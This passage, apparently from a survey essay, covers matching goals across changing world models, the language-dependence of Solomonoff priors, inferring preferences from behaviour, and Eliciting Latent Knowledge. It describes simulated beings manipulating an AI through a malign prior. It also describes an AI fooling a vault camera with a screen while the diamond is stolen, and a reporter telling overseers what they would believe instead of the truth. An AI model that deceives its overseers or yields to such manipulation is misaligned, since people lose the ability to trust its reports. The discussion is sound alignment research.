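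The agent's observations usually cycle through seven patterns. Two binary variables have only four combinations, so the model needs at least three variables. Hibbard argues that with enough training the agent will very probably learn the true rules, because they are the shortest that fit. The specification then matches r. Hibbard proves that the agent will leave the delusion box off, since it keeps track of r by observing s and v.

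"The variable I do not observe" identifies a variable by its relation to the agent. This pointer is short, and it works because exactly one variable fits. Hibbard acknowledges that the match fails if several variables fit or none do. It could also fail if the agent learned an equivalent model in another form. Because r is always the previous value of s, rules that can look back three steps do not need r. They make s depend on its own values two and three steps earlier, and v is the value of s two steps earlier. This model makes the same predictions but has no unobserved variable for the goal to refer to.

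For the physical world, Hibbard suggests a utility of 1 when John Smith is healthy. The paper assumes that suitable matching algorithms exist, so it doesn't supply the bits needed to describe John Smith and his health in terms of the learned model.

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, avoids pointing at anyone in particular. The setting is a cellular automaton, a world of cells that change state by a fixed rule, with no labels to show which patterns are agents. Oesterheld treats every finite pattern of cells as a possible agent. To find out what a pattern wants, imagine that a roughly rational chooser picked it in order to maximise some utility function u, and ask which u best explains the choice. By Bayes' theorem,

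P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) · P(u) / P(pattern),

where P(u) can be a simplicity prior. The pattern's welfare is the average of all the utility functions' values for the history of the world, weighted by these probabilities. The quantity to maximise is the sum of the welfare of all patterns at all times.

The prior penalises utility functions that someone could tailor to a pattern after the fact. Suppose a thousand patterns serve a 20-bit function equally well, and one of them is the only pattern that serves a 30-bit function. The 30-bit function explains that pattern a thousand times better, but its prior weight is 1,024 times smaller, so the two functions are almost equally probable.

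This removes the bits needed to locate an object, but the sum counts overlapping patterns separately. A block of 100 cells contains about 10³⁰ patterns, including every version of the block with a few cells missing. Blocks of rock or empty space contain just as many. Oesterheld relies on meaningless patterns getting a high probability only for constant utility functions, which don't affect any decision. The infinite sum may also diverge or depend on the order of its terms. A designer who cares about Alice in particular would still need a pointer to her.

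### Cheap pointers placed on purpose

Christiano argued in 2016 that a simplicity prior may favour worlds whose inhabitants have made themselves easy to point at, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) restated the argument. Suppose an AI uses Solomonoff's prior to predict what its camera will record. The true hypothesis consists of our physics and a pointer to this camera, and the pointer takes many bits because nothing in the laws of physics marks the camera out from a clump of dust. Many other short programs generate universes. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton whose very simple rules can produce rich behaviour, and Xu thinks it quite likely that beings with preferences appear in some such universe.

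If those beings want to influence the AI, they can simulate its camera data and write the result somewhere easy to describe in terms of their own physics. The AI then has another hypothesis that fits everything it has seen, consisting of their physics and a short pointer to the simulated data. The AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, interviewed by Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, suggests that this hypothesis might be 100 bits shorter than the true one, which would make it about 10³⁰ times as probable. The beings could then change the simulation whenever they chose. For example, they might have it predict a disaster unless the AI replaces itself with a program they prefer. The camera would eventually show that the prediction was false, but only after the AI had replaced itself.

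Whether the beings' hypothesis is shorter than the true one depends on how many data streams they imitate, because it must also specify which stream is ours. Suppose pointing to the camera takes 250 bits and pointing to the place where the beings write their output takes 100. If they imitate 2⁵⁰ different streams and treat them all alike, picking out ours takes another 50 bits, so their hypothesis is 100 bits shorter than the true one. If they imitate 2²⁰⁰ streams, it is 50 bits longer. Nobody knows the real numbers. The beings also have to guess which places the AI's description language can specify in few bits, although they can hedge by writing to several.

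One reply is that the universal prior is uncomputable. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that, strictly speaking, neither a program nor anyone inside it can use the prior or simulate someone who does. This rules out a literal search for universes that use the prior, but it weakens the rest of the argument less, because nobody needs to compute the prior to simulate a camera, and any real AI would use an approximation.

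Another reply is that there is no attack. If an AI reasons properly with the universal distribution and concludes that it may be in a simulation, then we should take that possibility seriously too. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* partly retracts its author's earlier support for this view. Kosoy answers that the AI and its designers see the same evidence from different positions. The saving in bits exists only for a pointer to the AI's own inputs, so the designers have no reason to share its conclusion. This seems a good answer if the beings imitate what the AI's camera records and not what the designers see.

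### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesian physicalism to do without a separate pointer. In infra-Bayesianism, an agent that cannot settle on one probability distribution keeps a set of them and judges each plan by its worst expected result across the set. A physicalist hypothesis is a joint belief about the history of the physical universe and the outputs of programs. The two are connected, for instance when the number on a screen depends on a program's output.

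The bridge transform uses this joint belief to work out which programs the universe runs. It compares what the hypothesis predicts about the physical world if a program outputs 0 with what it predicts if the program outputs 1. If the two predictions have nothing in common, the universe is running the program, but if they are identical, the hypothesis gives no reason to think so. For example, if a screen shows the output half the time and is blank otherwise, the two predictions share half their probability, so the universe runs the program with a probability of at least one half.

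The agent locates itself using its own source code, which takes a history of observations and outputs an action. For example, the input might be an observation of a red room. If the physical world would look different depending on whether the code then outputs "lift the left hand" or "lift the right hand", the universe contains the agent looking at a red room. The hypothesis doesn't need a map from particles to pixels.

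This also changes which strange hypotheses have short descriptions. Kosoy's example is a towel thrown over the camera. For an ordinary agent, the hypothesis "when every pixel goes black, the strength of electromagnetism changes" is only slightly longer to describe than normal physics. In terms of particles it is much longer, because the law would have to describe the camera.

The hypothesis still needs some bits to specify how physical events depend on the outputs of programs. When Filan asked how much work that takes, Kosoy replied that the agent starts with a broad prior over such connections and narrows it down with evidence. Kosoy and Appel hope that agents of this kind will need less evidence to learn, but they have not proved this.

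The theory differs from UDASSA on copies. In the theory, all that matters is whether the universe runs the agent's code on a given input, so a second server running the same code adds nothing. Kosoy argues that the number of copies has no clear meaning, since a computer might have thicker wires or compute every byte twice to catch errors. Christiano draws the opposite conclusion from a similar case. He argues that a computer two atoms thick has two layers to point at, so splitting it into two computers, each one atom thick, leaves the total weight unchanged.

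Goals in this theory are also about programs. To make an agent want diamonds, the designer writes a program for a physics in which "diamond" is defined, and the agent tries to get the universe to run that program with a lot of diamond in it. In effect, the agent searches the new model for a running copy of the old one. The agent then values a simulated diamond as much as a real one, which the designer may not have intended. The search may also find nothing when the two models only nearly agree, since a corridor of 1,001 cells need not run the program for a corridor of 1,000.

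### The monotonicity problem

The bridge transform can establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed physics might reveal it running at a finer scale. The agent plans for the worst case, so if it disliked a program, it would always assume that the program runs, whatever the agent did, and the dislike could never affect a decision. Kosoy and Appel therefore require that running more programs never makes things worse by the agent's standards. They call this requirement the monotonicity principle.

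For an agent that cares only about being in a red room and being in a green room, no outcome can be worse than being in neither or better than being in both. More generally, an agent that follows this principle can never count a person's suffering as worse than nothing, or any outcome as worse than the destruction of the universe. People plainly can imagine worse outcomes. Kosoy calls the principle the weirdest and most controversial part of the framework and has no settled explanation of how human preferences fit it.

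A 2025 revision introduced a "conservative" bridge transform. It starts from only those possibilities allowed by the original transform in which the universe runs as few programs as the hypothesis permits. An agent using it can therefore conclude that a program is not running, and can dislike any computation.

Under the original transform, a more precise hypothesis never adds a possibility that the vaguer one excluded. The conservative revision gives up this useful property. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2, and only one physical history is possible. If the agent doesn't know the output, the conservative transform implies that the program is not running, because nothing physical depends on the output. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe does run the program, although nothing physical has changed.

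## Does the choice depend on the description language?

Every length in the corridor example is measured in some language, such as Python or the code for whole numbers. Another language would give different lengths, and a different bridge might be the shortest. The invariance theorem limits how much lengths can differ between two languages, but this limit is often larger than the difference in length between two rival bridges.

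### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines, and let K_U(x) and K_V(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs that print x on each. The theorem is that

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c for every x,

where c depends on the two machines but not on x.

Because U is universal, there is an interpreter for V, a string e such that U given e followed by any program q prints whatever V prints given q. Let p be the shortest program for x on V. Then e followed by p is a program for x on U, and its length is K_V(x) plus the length of e, so c is the length of the interpreter. Swapping the machines gives a bound in the other direction. The proof also works for conditional complexity, because both machines can receive the same two models as input.

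Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each found the theorem in the 1960s, and many people regard it as the birth of algorithmic information theory, as Sterkenburg (2016) notes in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam’s Razor*. It convinced researchers that the choice of machine hardly matters. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, calls K "nearly independent" of the machine, and *Law without law* (2017), which applies the theory to physics, fixes an arbitrary one. Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, agrees that a constant does little harm when the strings are long enough, but points out that work on AI and physics often deals with short ones. The same concern applies to a rule for merging two cells, which is a very short string.

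### Reversing a ranking

Suppose bridge a has a shorter program than bridge b on machine U. We can build a machine V that prints b when its input is 0, and runs U(p) when its input is 1 followed by p. V is universal, because it can run any program for U after one extra bit. On V, bridge b has length 1 bit. Every other bridge is one bit longer than it was on U, so at least 2 bits long, assuming U has no program of length zero. So b now has a shorter program than a, however much longer its program was on U.

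This does not contradict the theorem. Simulating U on V takes only one bit, but simulating V on U takes a full description of b, so the constant in that direction is at least roughly K_U(b).

Müller uses the same construction on a record of a million coin tosses. A natural machine gives the record a probability of about 2 to the power of minus 1,000,000, while the altered machine gives it more than one half. Muhlstein (2020), in *The Relativity of Induction*, proves that for any ordering of a finite set of hypotheses, some language produces that ordering. For the 998 merging bridges, V could print the first bridge on our list when the input is 0, the second when it is 10, the third when it is 110 and so on, and run U(p) when the input is 998 ones followed by p. Muhlstein adds that no finite amount of data prevents this, since we can pick the language after seeing the data and reorder only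 the hypotheses that still fit.

### Why more data do not help

The usual reply is that the constant stops mattering as data accumulate, because any two Solomonoff priors will almost surely come to agree in their predictions. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls this the convergence reply. Suppose the true hypothesis starts 100 bits behind a rival because of an unlucky choice of machine. If the true hypothesis predicts every observation with certainty and the rival gives each one a probability of 1/2, the true hypothesis gains one bit per observation and catches up after 100 observations.

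When bridges agree on all the data, the data can't change which one is preferred, so the designer's initial choice of description language permanently determines which one is selected.

*Realism about the external world* (2026) deals with the dependence on description language differently, counting a claim as a prediction of its theory only if it holds for every universal machine. That seems sensible for a theory of physics, but it would leave no ranking of bridges, because for any two bridges, some machine reverses their order.

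Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how badly AIXI, an idealised agent that maximises reward, can behave when evidence cannot correct its prior. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they construct a prior that gives a large weight to a "hell" hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives no further reward once the agent departs from it. The prior is still universal, since every other hypothesis keeps some weight. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI will follow the policy as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so, on a scale from 0 to 1. While the agent obeys, the hell hypothesis predicts exactly what the ordinary prior predicts, so no observation counts against it. With ε at 0.01, the agent remains 99% sure of the hell hypothesis. If the policy is to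 predict one bit in three correctly, AIXI will follow it even though random guessing would do better.

Another of their machines makes AIXI indifferent between actions. Each of its programs starts with m bits that flip some of the agent's first m actions. Averaging over all the ways of flipping them makes those actions seem to have no effect, so an agent that cares only about those m steps has no reason to prefer any action. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which keeps AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, from acting at all.

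For AIXI, exploring more is at least a partial remedy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its weight and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that tries something forbidden will discover that there is no hell. Exploration doesn't help in the same way in the corridor, because no move there will reveal which cell the designer meant.

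### Gaps that survive a change of language

For two given machines U and V, the theorem guarantees that a large enough difference in description length keeps its direction. Suppose a's description is g bits shorter than b's on U. Moving to V can lengthen a's description by at most the length of an interpreter for U written for V, and can shorten b's by at most the length of an interpreter for V written for U. If g is larger than the combined length of the two interpreters, a's description is still shorter on V.

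For real languages, the length of the interpreter varies widely. Brainfuck is a deliberately tiny programming language with eight commands. A Python program of fewer than 200 characters, or about 1,500 bits, can run seven of them (all but the one that reads input) by turning each into a line of Python. Writing an interpreter for the whole of Python in Brainfuck would probably take hundreds of thousands of bits. Translating between dialects of one language can take far fewer. If two versions of Python differ only in numbering the cells from the left or from the right, a line such as "i=1002-i" converts the input and a similar one converts the result. Together the two lines take about 130 bits, in either direction.

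Even 130 bits is large in the corridor, where the longest merging rule is only 14 bits longer than the shortest when written with the code for whole numbers. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that any ranking of the 998 merging bridges would stay the same if only the numbering of the cells changed.

A designer can rule out nearly all scrambled lookup tables by fixing any ordinary description language in advance. On any machine, nearly all of these tables need close to the 9,976 bits it takes to list them, and a merging rule is much shorter than that in any ordinary language. Machine V could promote a scramble only because someone built V with that scramble in mind.

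### Grue in the corridor

Ordinary words raise the same problem as machines. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the colour "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone observes it before some future date T, or if it is blue and nobody observes it before then. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue, but the hypotheses "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" differ on emeralds first observed after T.

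Grue's definition mentions a date because it is written in terms of green and blue, so the date doesn't show that grue is more complicated in itself. Suppose "bleen" is defined like grue, but with the two colours swapped. Someone who grew up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if first observed before T, and otherwise bleen", so for them the definition of green would need a date. Neth connects this to programs. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but only because of which operations Python treats as basic.

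In the corridor, the rule "i if i<=2 else i-1" merges new cells 2 and 3, next to the left wall. Let t be the number of steps the agent has taken. Replacing the 2 with "(2 if t<9999 else 999)" gives a rule that merges cells 2 and 3 until step 9,999, and from then on merges cells 999 and 1,000, next to the right wall. This rule is 21 characters longer, so the original is 168 bits shorter in Python.

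Suppose that in another dialect the numeral 2 means two before step 9,999 and 999 from then on, while the numeral 999 means 999 before that step and two from then on. The two texts then swap meanings. The short text describes the switching bridge and the long one describes the steady bridge, so the switching bridge's description is 168 bits shorter. An interpreter between the two dialects has to contain the step number and both values, which makes it long enough for the theorem to allow this reversal.

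With emeralds, someone will find a new one after T and see which prediction was right. But in the corridor, the left-hand and right-hand merges each mispredict two moves, so if the agent uses both ends equally, the switching bridge fits as well as the steady one before and after the switch. If the goal is to stand in old cell 500, an agent using the switching bridge waits in new cell 501 until step 9,999 and then moves to new cell 500, although nothing it has observed explains the move.

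### What the prior assumes

Sterkenburg argues that the machines don't share even a general preference for simplicity that would hold despite their disagreements about particular cases. The argument uses a theorem by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter about two ways to build a predictor. One is to feed coin tosses to a universal machine and record how probable each output is. The other is to give every "effective" hypothesis a positive weight and average their predictions. A hypothesis is effective if a program can compute better and better lower estimates of its probabilities, and the weights must be effective in the same sense. According to the theorem, using the first method with every universal machine gives exactly the same set of predictors as using the second with every such choice of weights.

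So choosing a machine amounts to choosing the weights, and the machines need only have in common that they give every effective hypothesis some weight. Sterkenburg concludes that the prior encodes an assumption of effectiveness, not simplicity. This also undermines a popular argument for Occam's razor, that Solomonoff's predictors favour simplicity and provably converge to the truth. The proof assumes that an effective process generates the data, so it shows only that predictors based on an assumption of effectiveness succeed when that assumption is true.

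Solomonoff spent a long time looking for an objective machine and regarded the dependence on the choice of machine as "a serious flaw in the concept", but later accepted that choice as a way to put in prior information. A designer could do this for bridges by building a machine on which the intended bridge has a short program. But the designer would already have to know which bridge that was, and this knowledge would select the bridge, rather than the preference for short programs.

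### Neth's dilemma

Convergence is less reassuring than it seems, even for ordinary prediction. No program can compute a Solomonoff prior, so any real agent has to use an approximation, and Neth argues that approximations may never converge.

The reason comes from an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sterkenburg summarizes. Given any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better on it than guessing. Every computable prior therefore gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations may give probability zero to different sequences. Neth infers from a result by Nielsen and Stewart that, when this happens, at least one of them assigns a positive probability to shared evidence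 driving them towards maximal disagreement.

Answering the worry about language by appealing to convergence requires a prior that no agent can compute, and replacing that prior with a computable approximation loses the guarantee of convergence. One could reply that the agent's real prior is the ideal one and that the approximation is only a tool for reporting it. Neth doubts that a physical agent can have an uncomputable prior. If Neth is right, two agents with different languages might not settle on the same new model, and a designer would face that disagreement before having to choose a bridge.

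### The designer's language and very small machines

The designer's own language is an obvious choice for describing the bridges, since the question is what the designer meant. It also existed before anyone compared the bridges, which rules out machines like V. It may carry useful knowledge too. Muhlstein describes real learners as starting from beliefs that evolution, culture and earlier science have shaped, and a language in which "carbon" is a short word reflects some of those beliefs.

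The old language has no words for the states of the new model, so somebody has to add them, and the choice of words can determine which bridge is chosen. If the designer numbers the cells of both corridors from the left, the short rule "min(i,n)" merges the two cells at the right-hand end, which spoils the goal of standing there. If the designer numbers them from the right, the same rule merges the two cells at the left-hand end, which doesn't affect the goal.

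Another proposal is to allow only machines that have a short interpreter on some reference machine. If the limit is 100 bits, no permitted machine can make a bridge more than 100 bits shorter than it is on the reference machine. That would exclude Müller's machine, whose interpreter has to contain a million random bits, but a gap of 14 bits between two bridges could still be reversed. The limit would not necessarily exclude dogmatic priors either. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, with ε at 1/1,000, the bad machine can imitate the good one after 10 extra bits. An interpreter for the bad machine on the good one needs little more than descriptions of the good machine, the policy and ε, and a policy such as "do nothing" has a very short description.

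The limit also depends on the reference machine. Muhlstein points out that every language is the simplest by its own standard, because it needs no interpreter to run its own programs but needs one to run programs in any other language. Leike and Hutter likewise object that asking for small interpreters only moves the choice to the reference machine.

### Averaging over machines

Müller tried to avoid a reference machine. He reasoned that unnatural machines are hard to imitate: V can imitate U after a single bit, but U needs a full description of b to imitate V. His method starts with any universal machine, feeds it random bits, and tracks which machine it is imitating, considering only universal machines. If this random walk settled into a stable pattern, the share of time it spent on each machine could serve as that machine's weight. Averaging over the machines with these weights would give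 every string a probability that favours no particular machine.

The walk has no stable pattern, so the weights do not exist. Müller constructs an endless series of universal machines in which the walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, from the third to the fourth with probability 7/8, and so on. The chance of staying in the series forever is the product of these probabilities, about 0.289. Because this chance is above zero, the walk never settles.

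Stable weights do exist for some smaller sets of machines, but there is no unique natural set. If one set has stable weights, so does the set we get by renaming all the outputs. In Müller's example, one description of a box of gas might list the particles' positions first, and another their velocities. Neither description is more correct, but they can give the same state of the gas different complexities. Müller thinks every attempt to remove the constants will run into this ambiguity. Numbering the cells of a corridor from the other end is the same kind of renaming.

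A designer who instead chose the weights on machines by hand would still, in effect, be choosing a machine, provided a program can compute the weights. The average is then another effective mixture of effective hypotheses, and the theorem that Sterkenburg relies on implies that some single machine would give the same predictions.

### Simplicity from hierarchical models

Hierarchical Bayesian models can produce a preference for simplicity without counting bits. They divide the probability among broad theories first, and then among the specific versions of each theory. If a theory has few versions, each can get a large share. Suppose one theory places the merged pair next to a wall and has two versions, while another allows it to be anywhere and has 998. If each theory gets probability 1/2, a merge next to a wall gets 1/4 from the first theory and 1/1,996 from the second, while a merge in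 the middle gets only 1/1,996. The merge at the wall is 500 times as probable.

This depends on how we group the versions. The theory "the merged pair starts at cell 617 or cell 618" also has two versions, and if we replace the theory about walls with it, those two merges become 500 times as probable as the others. *Simplicity and indifference* illustrates the difficulty with a puzzle by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. A factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. The chance that the next cube has a side under 1 centimetre is 1/2 if we spread the probability evenly over lengths, but 1/8 if we spread it evenly over volumes.

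The simplicity prior also comes from a uniform distribution, since it treats a machine's input as fair coin tosses. But another machine will run the same sequence of tosses as a different program.

*Simplicity and indifference* accepts that some language must be privileged, but acknowledges that it is unclear how to define that language. It argues that the problem is not special to Solomonoff. If expecting grue emeralds is irrational whatever language we speak, then something objective must favour "green". The essay tentatively suggests building the language from natural properties. That would probably rule out the bridge that switches at step 9,999. It would not obviously help us choose between the two steady merges at the ends of the corridor, because both rules use the same words, "wall", "neighbour" and "cell", and differ only in which wall they start from.

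## Is the shortest bridge the one the designer meant?

The hope that the shortest bridge is also the intended one rests on three premises. The first is that designers write goals in terms of simple concepts. The second is that a good new model still contains those concepts, or parts from which a short program can build them. The third is that deviant bridges need extra clauses, such as the clause that makes a bridge switch cells at step 9,999.

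The corridor is a counterexample to the premise about extra clauses, because the two end merges are equally short but only one translates "stand in old cell 500" correctly. Corridors are unusually symmetrical, though, so the premise might still hold for people and diamonds.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

If someone sets a 6 a.m. alarm every evening and presses snooze every morning, most of us would say that they want to get up early and are bad at it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) ask whether an observer who prefers short descriptions would reach the same conclusion.

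In their setup, a policy π specifies what the person does in every state. A reward function R gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. A planner p takes a reward function and returns a policy, so it contains all the person's skills, habits and mistakes. The pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π. The observer already knows all of π, so further observation can't help choose between compatible pairs.

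Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can ignore its input and return π. The usual solution to this kind of problem is to choose the simplest candidate, but three degenerate pairs are also very simple.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | What it implies about the sleeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p_π, 0) | Returns π, whatever the reward | Always 0 | Wants nothing and acts out of habit |
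| (p_g, R_π) | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to press snooze, and to do everything else they do |
| (−p_g, −R_π) | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for what the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do and always does what they hate most |

To see why these pairs are short, start from any compatible pair. Applying its planner to its reward gives π, and a few more instructions turn π into any of the three. So for every compatible pair (p, R),

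K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c,

where c is the length of those instructions. No compatible pair can be more than c bits shorter than a degenerate one.

This is false in some languages, such as one built to encode the reasonable pair as the single symbol 0. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only "c-reasonable" languages, in which these conversions, and reversing the signs of both planner and reward, add at most c bits. Ordinary programming languages probably qualify, since the conversions need little more than a loop, a comparison and some minus signs. They leave it to intuition how small c must be, and call what makes a language reasonable a long-standing open problem.

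### Is the reasonable pair any longer?

The inequality alone does not show that a simplicity prior would choose a degenerate pair. Suppose c is 100 bits and the reasonable pair is the shortest of all. A degenerate pair could then be 100 bits longer, which would make its weight about 10³⁰ times smaller. The argument also requires the reasonable pair to be much longer than the shortest one, which Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture.

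They give three arguments for it. First, a reasonable pair has to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such detail, since they imply either that the person makes no mistakes or that every action is equally mistaken. Second, judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between people and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one set takes extra bits. Third, people have spent thousands of years looking for a simple way to infer preferences from behaviour, without success.

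One reply is that these points show that the reasonable pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for π. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that generates it might do so by describing what people want and how they try to get it. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain that same description, plus a few instructions.

The reply also includes a comparison with physics, where we split the history of the universe into laws and initial conditions. We could instead use a degenerate pair, with no initial conditions and a "law" that outputs the whole history. This pair is at most slightly longer than the best one, yet few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The comparison isn't exact, because a physicist who only wants predictions can use either pair, whereas anyone who wants to help the sleeper has to choose.

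The centuries of failure to find a simple method are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they show at most that there is no quick method. Given π and the length of its shortest program, a short program can run all programs of that length in parallel until one prints π. This search might take longer than the age of the universe, but if the program it found contained the reasonable pair, the biases could be derived from π with few extra bits.

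The conjecture still seems plausible, for a different reason. The shortest program for human behaviour probably describes how a brain works, and a brain probably doesn't have one part that represents what the person wants and another that pursues it. The reasonable pair would then need extra bits to specify which parts count as wants and which as mistakes.

### The reversed reward

Another of their results doesn't depend on the conjecture. The planner −p is defined to do with any reward R what p would do with −R. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R, because the two minus signs cancel. The reversed pair (−p, −R) is therefore compatible with π, and its length differs from the original pair's by at most c.

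The difference in length can even be zero. Suppose a person's reward is "healthy-sick", the number of healthy people minus the number of sick ones, and the planner's program uses the instruction "max". Replacing these with "sick-healthy" and "min" changes neither the program's number of characters nor the behaviour it produces. But an AI that maximised the second reward would make people ill.

Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the degenerate pairs also score well if we count computing time. If we penalise only the reward's length, the best reward is zero everywhere, and if we penalise only the planner's length, the greedy planner scores well. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar lengths doesn't solve the problem either, because a pair can meet that requirement by using the first degenerate pair in some states and the second in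 the others.

### What carries over to bridges

A bridge differs from a planner because the designer has already supplied the goal. So an agent choosing a bridge can't decide that the designer wanted nothing, or reverse the utility function and compensate with a reversed planner. The theorem therefore doesn't apply directly to bridges.

But two changes to a bridge can still cancel out. In de Blanc's corridor example, the agent's goal is to stand at the right end. A mirror-image bridge swaps the two ends, the actions "step left" and "step right", and the sensor's two end readings. It predicts everything correctly but sends the agent to the wrong end. De Blanc excludes it by fixing the actions and readings in advance. If the bridge also had to specify which signals mean "left" and which mean "right", as it might for an agent with an unfamiliar body, the mirror image would be just as short as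 the intended bridge.

### What a known planner adds

Later work mostly avoids learning the planner and the reward together. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume a fixed planner and work out exactly how far real behaviour can depart from it before the inferred reward is wrong. They also show how ambiguous the reward remains when the planner is right.

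Some ambiguity always remains. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that behaviour then determines the reward only up to a "potential". A potential assigns each state a number, which is added to the agent's reward when it enters the state and subtracted when it leaves. These changes cancel in the long run, so the same behaviour remains best. This ambiguity is much milder than a reversed reward.

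How much we can recover depends on how much we assume about the planner. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a person who is still finding out which kinds of film they like. Suppose only that the person's average loss, compared with always watching their favourite kind, shrinks to zero. Then we can do well by guessing that their favourite is whatever kind they watched last. But no method can reliably recover the whole reward function, because someone who ends up watching only thrillers doesn't show which kind they like second best.

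A stronger assumption is that the person chooses each kind of film with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is their current estimate of its reward, and that these estimates approach the truth. Under this assumption, someone who picks thrillers 2.7 times as often as comedies values thrillers about one unit more. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that counting the choices then recovers the rewards, once we fix their sum. Because of what it assumes about the planner, the method needs no preference for simple rewards.

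If several rewards remain possible, an agent can plan for the worst of them, as *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes. In the corridor, an agent that splits its time equally between new cells 500 and 501 satisfies the goal at least half the time under every merging bridge. But if the possible rewards include both R and −R, any gain under one is an equal loss under the other, so planning for the worst case gives the agent no reason to help.

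### The vault and the diamond

In *Occam's razor*, the observer sees only behaviour. A designer may be able to look inside the new model, which seems an advantage. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine this case and ask how to express a predictive model's information about the world in human terms.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor uses the camera's recent images and a proposed series of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI searches for actions that lead to videos that people approve of. Some of those actions might put a screen with a picture of the diamond in front of the camera while a thief takes the real one. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the screen, so its internal state contains the information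 that people need.

The designer therefore trains a second program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The training data come from cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. The reporter is a bridge from the predictor's world model to the human one.

Christiano and colleagues treat both models as Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. One of the two reporters they describe, the direct translator, computes each human variable from the predictor's variables. For example, the predictor might have a variable for what is at each position in space, while a person has one for whether the diamond is in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator searches the positions for the diamond, then reports which of those three places it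 is in.

The human simulator takes only the actions and the video from the predictor. It works out what a person would conclude from them and reports that conclusion.

Both reporters get every training question right if the labels are correct. If people sometimes make mistakes, the simulator does better, because it reproduces them. When the AI fools the camera in a way that nobody watching would notice, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe.

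### When the translator is longer

A length penalty might favor the translator over the simulator, because the simulator has to contain a whole human model of the world and a method of reasoning with it, whereas the translator needs only a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. If people use 1,000 concepts and each takes 100 bits to define, the translator needs 100,000 bits. If a human model takes a million bits, the simulator is ten times as long.

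But only the translator's length depends on how the predictor works. Suppose a more advanced predictor represents the world so differently that each concept takes 2,000 bits to define. The translator then takes two million bits and the simulator still takes one million, so the penalty selects the simulator. Training a separate reporter for each question helps, because a translator for one question defines only a few concepts. In principle, though, even one definition could grow longer than the human model.

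The translation between two models gets longer when the relation between them is irregular. A larger predictor does not by itself require a longer translation, since the rule "look through every position for a diamond" is the same length for a thousand positions as for a trillion. Christiano and colleagues give the example of adding layers of physics between the two models, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, though they don't consider it very realistic. They worry more about predictors whose concepts people would not recognise at all. A predictor might also forecast social trends from principles that don't involve any individual's beliefs. These cases count against the premise that a good new model contains the designer's concepts in a form that a short program can use.

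Measuring length by K(φ given M₀ and M₁), which counts only the correspondence between the models, makes the problem worse. The human model is M₀, so its length isn't counted, and the simulator only has to feed it the video. The simulator can then be shorter than the translator even when the predictor is simple. Even if we count the human model, the simulator can reuse most of it from a predictor that has learned how people think.

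Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that work with many different predictors. The penalty would apply to a simulator, which works with any predictor that outputs video, but not to a translator, which fits one predictor and gives nonsense with others. However, a simulator could avoid the penalty by first checking that it has the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers otherwise. This check adds little to the simulator's length if the predictor itself has a short description, as a simulation of simple physical laws would.

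Another idea, from an entry in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to compress the predictor's state into a summary that can still be used to answer many questions but no longer reveals what the camera shows. But the most compact summary might come from a human simulator, which discards everything that means nothing to a person. The center is unsure whether any practical program could compute such a summary, and thinks a real compressor would probably translate directly in some places and imitate people in others.

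These counterexamples all describe possible predictors, because the aim was a method that works in the worst case. They show that a length penalty can select the simulator, but not how often it would.

### Interpretations that make the teacher right

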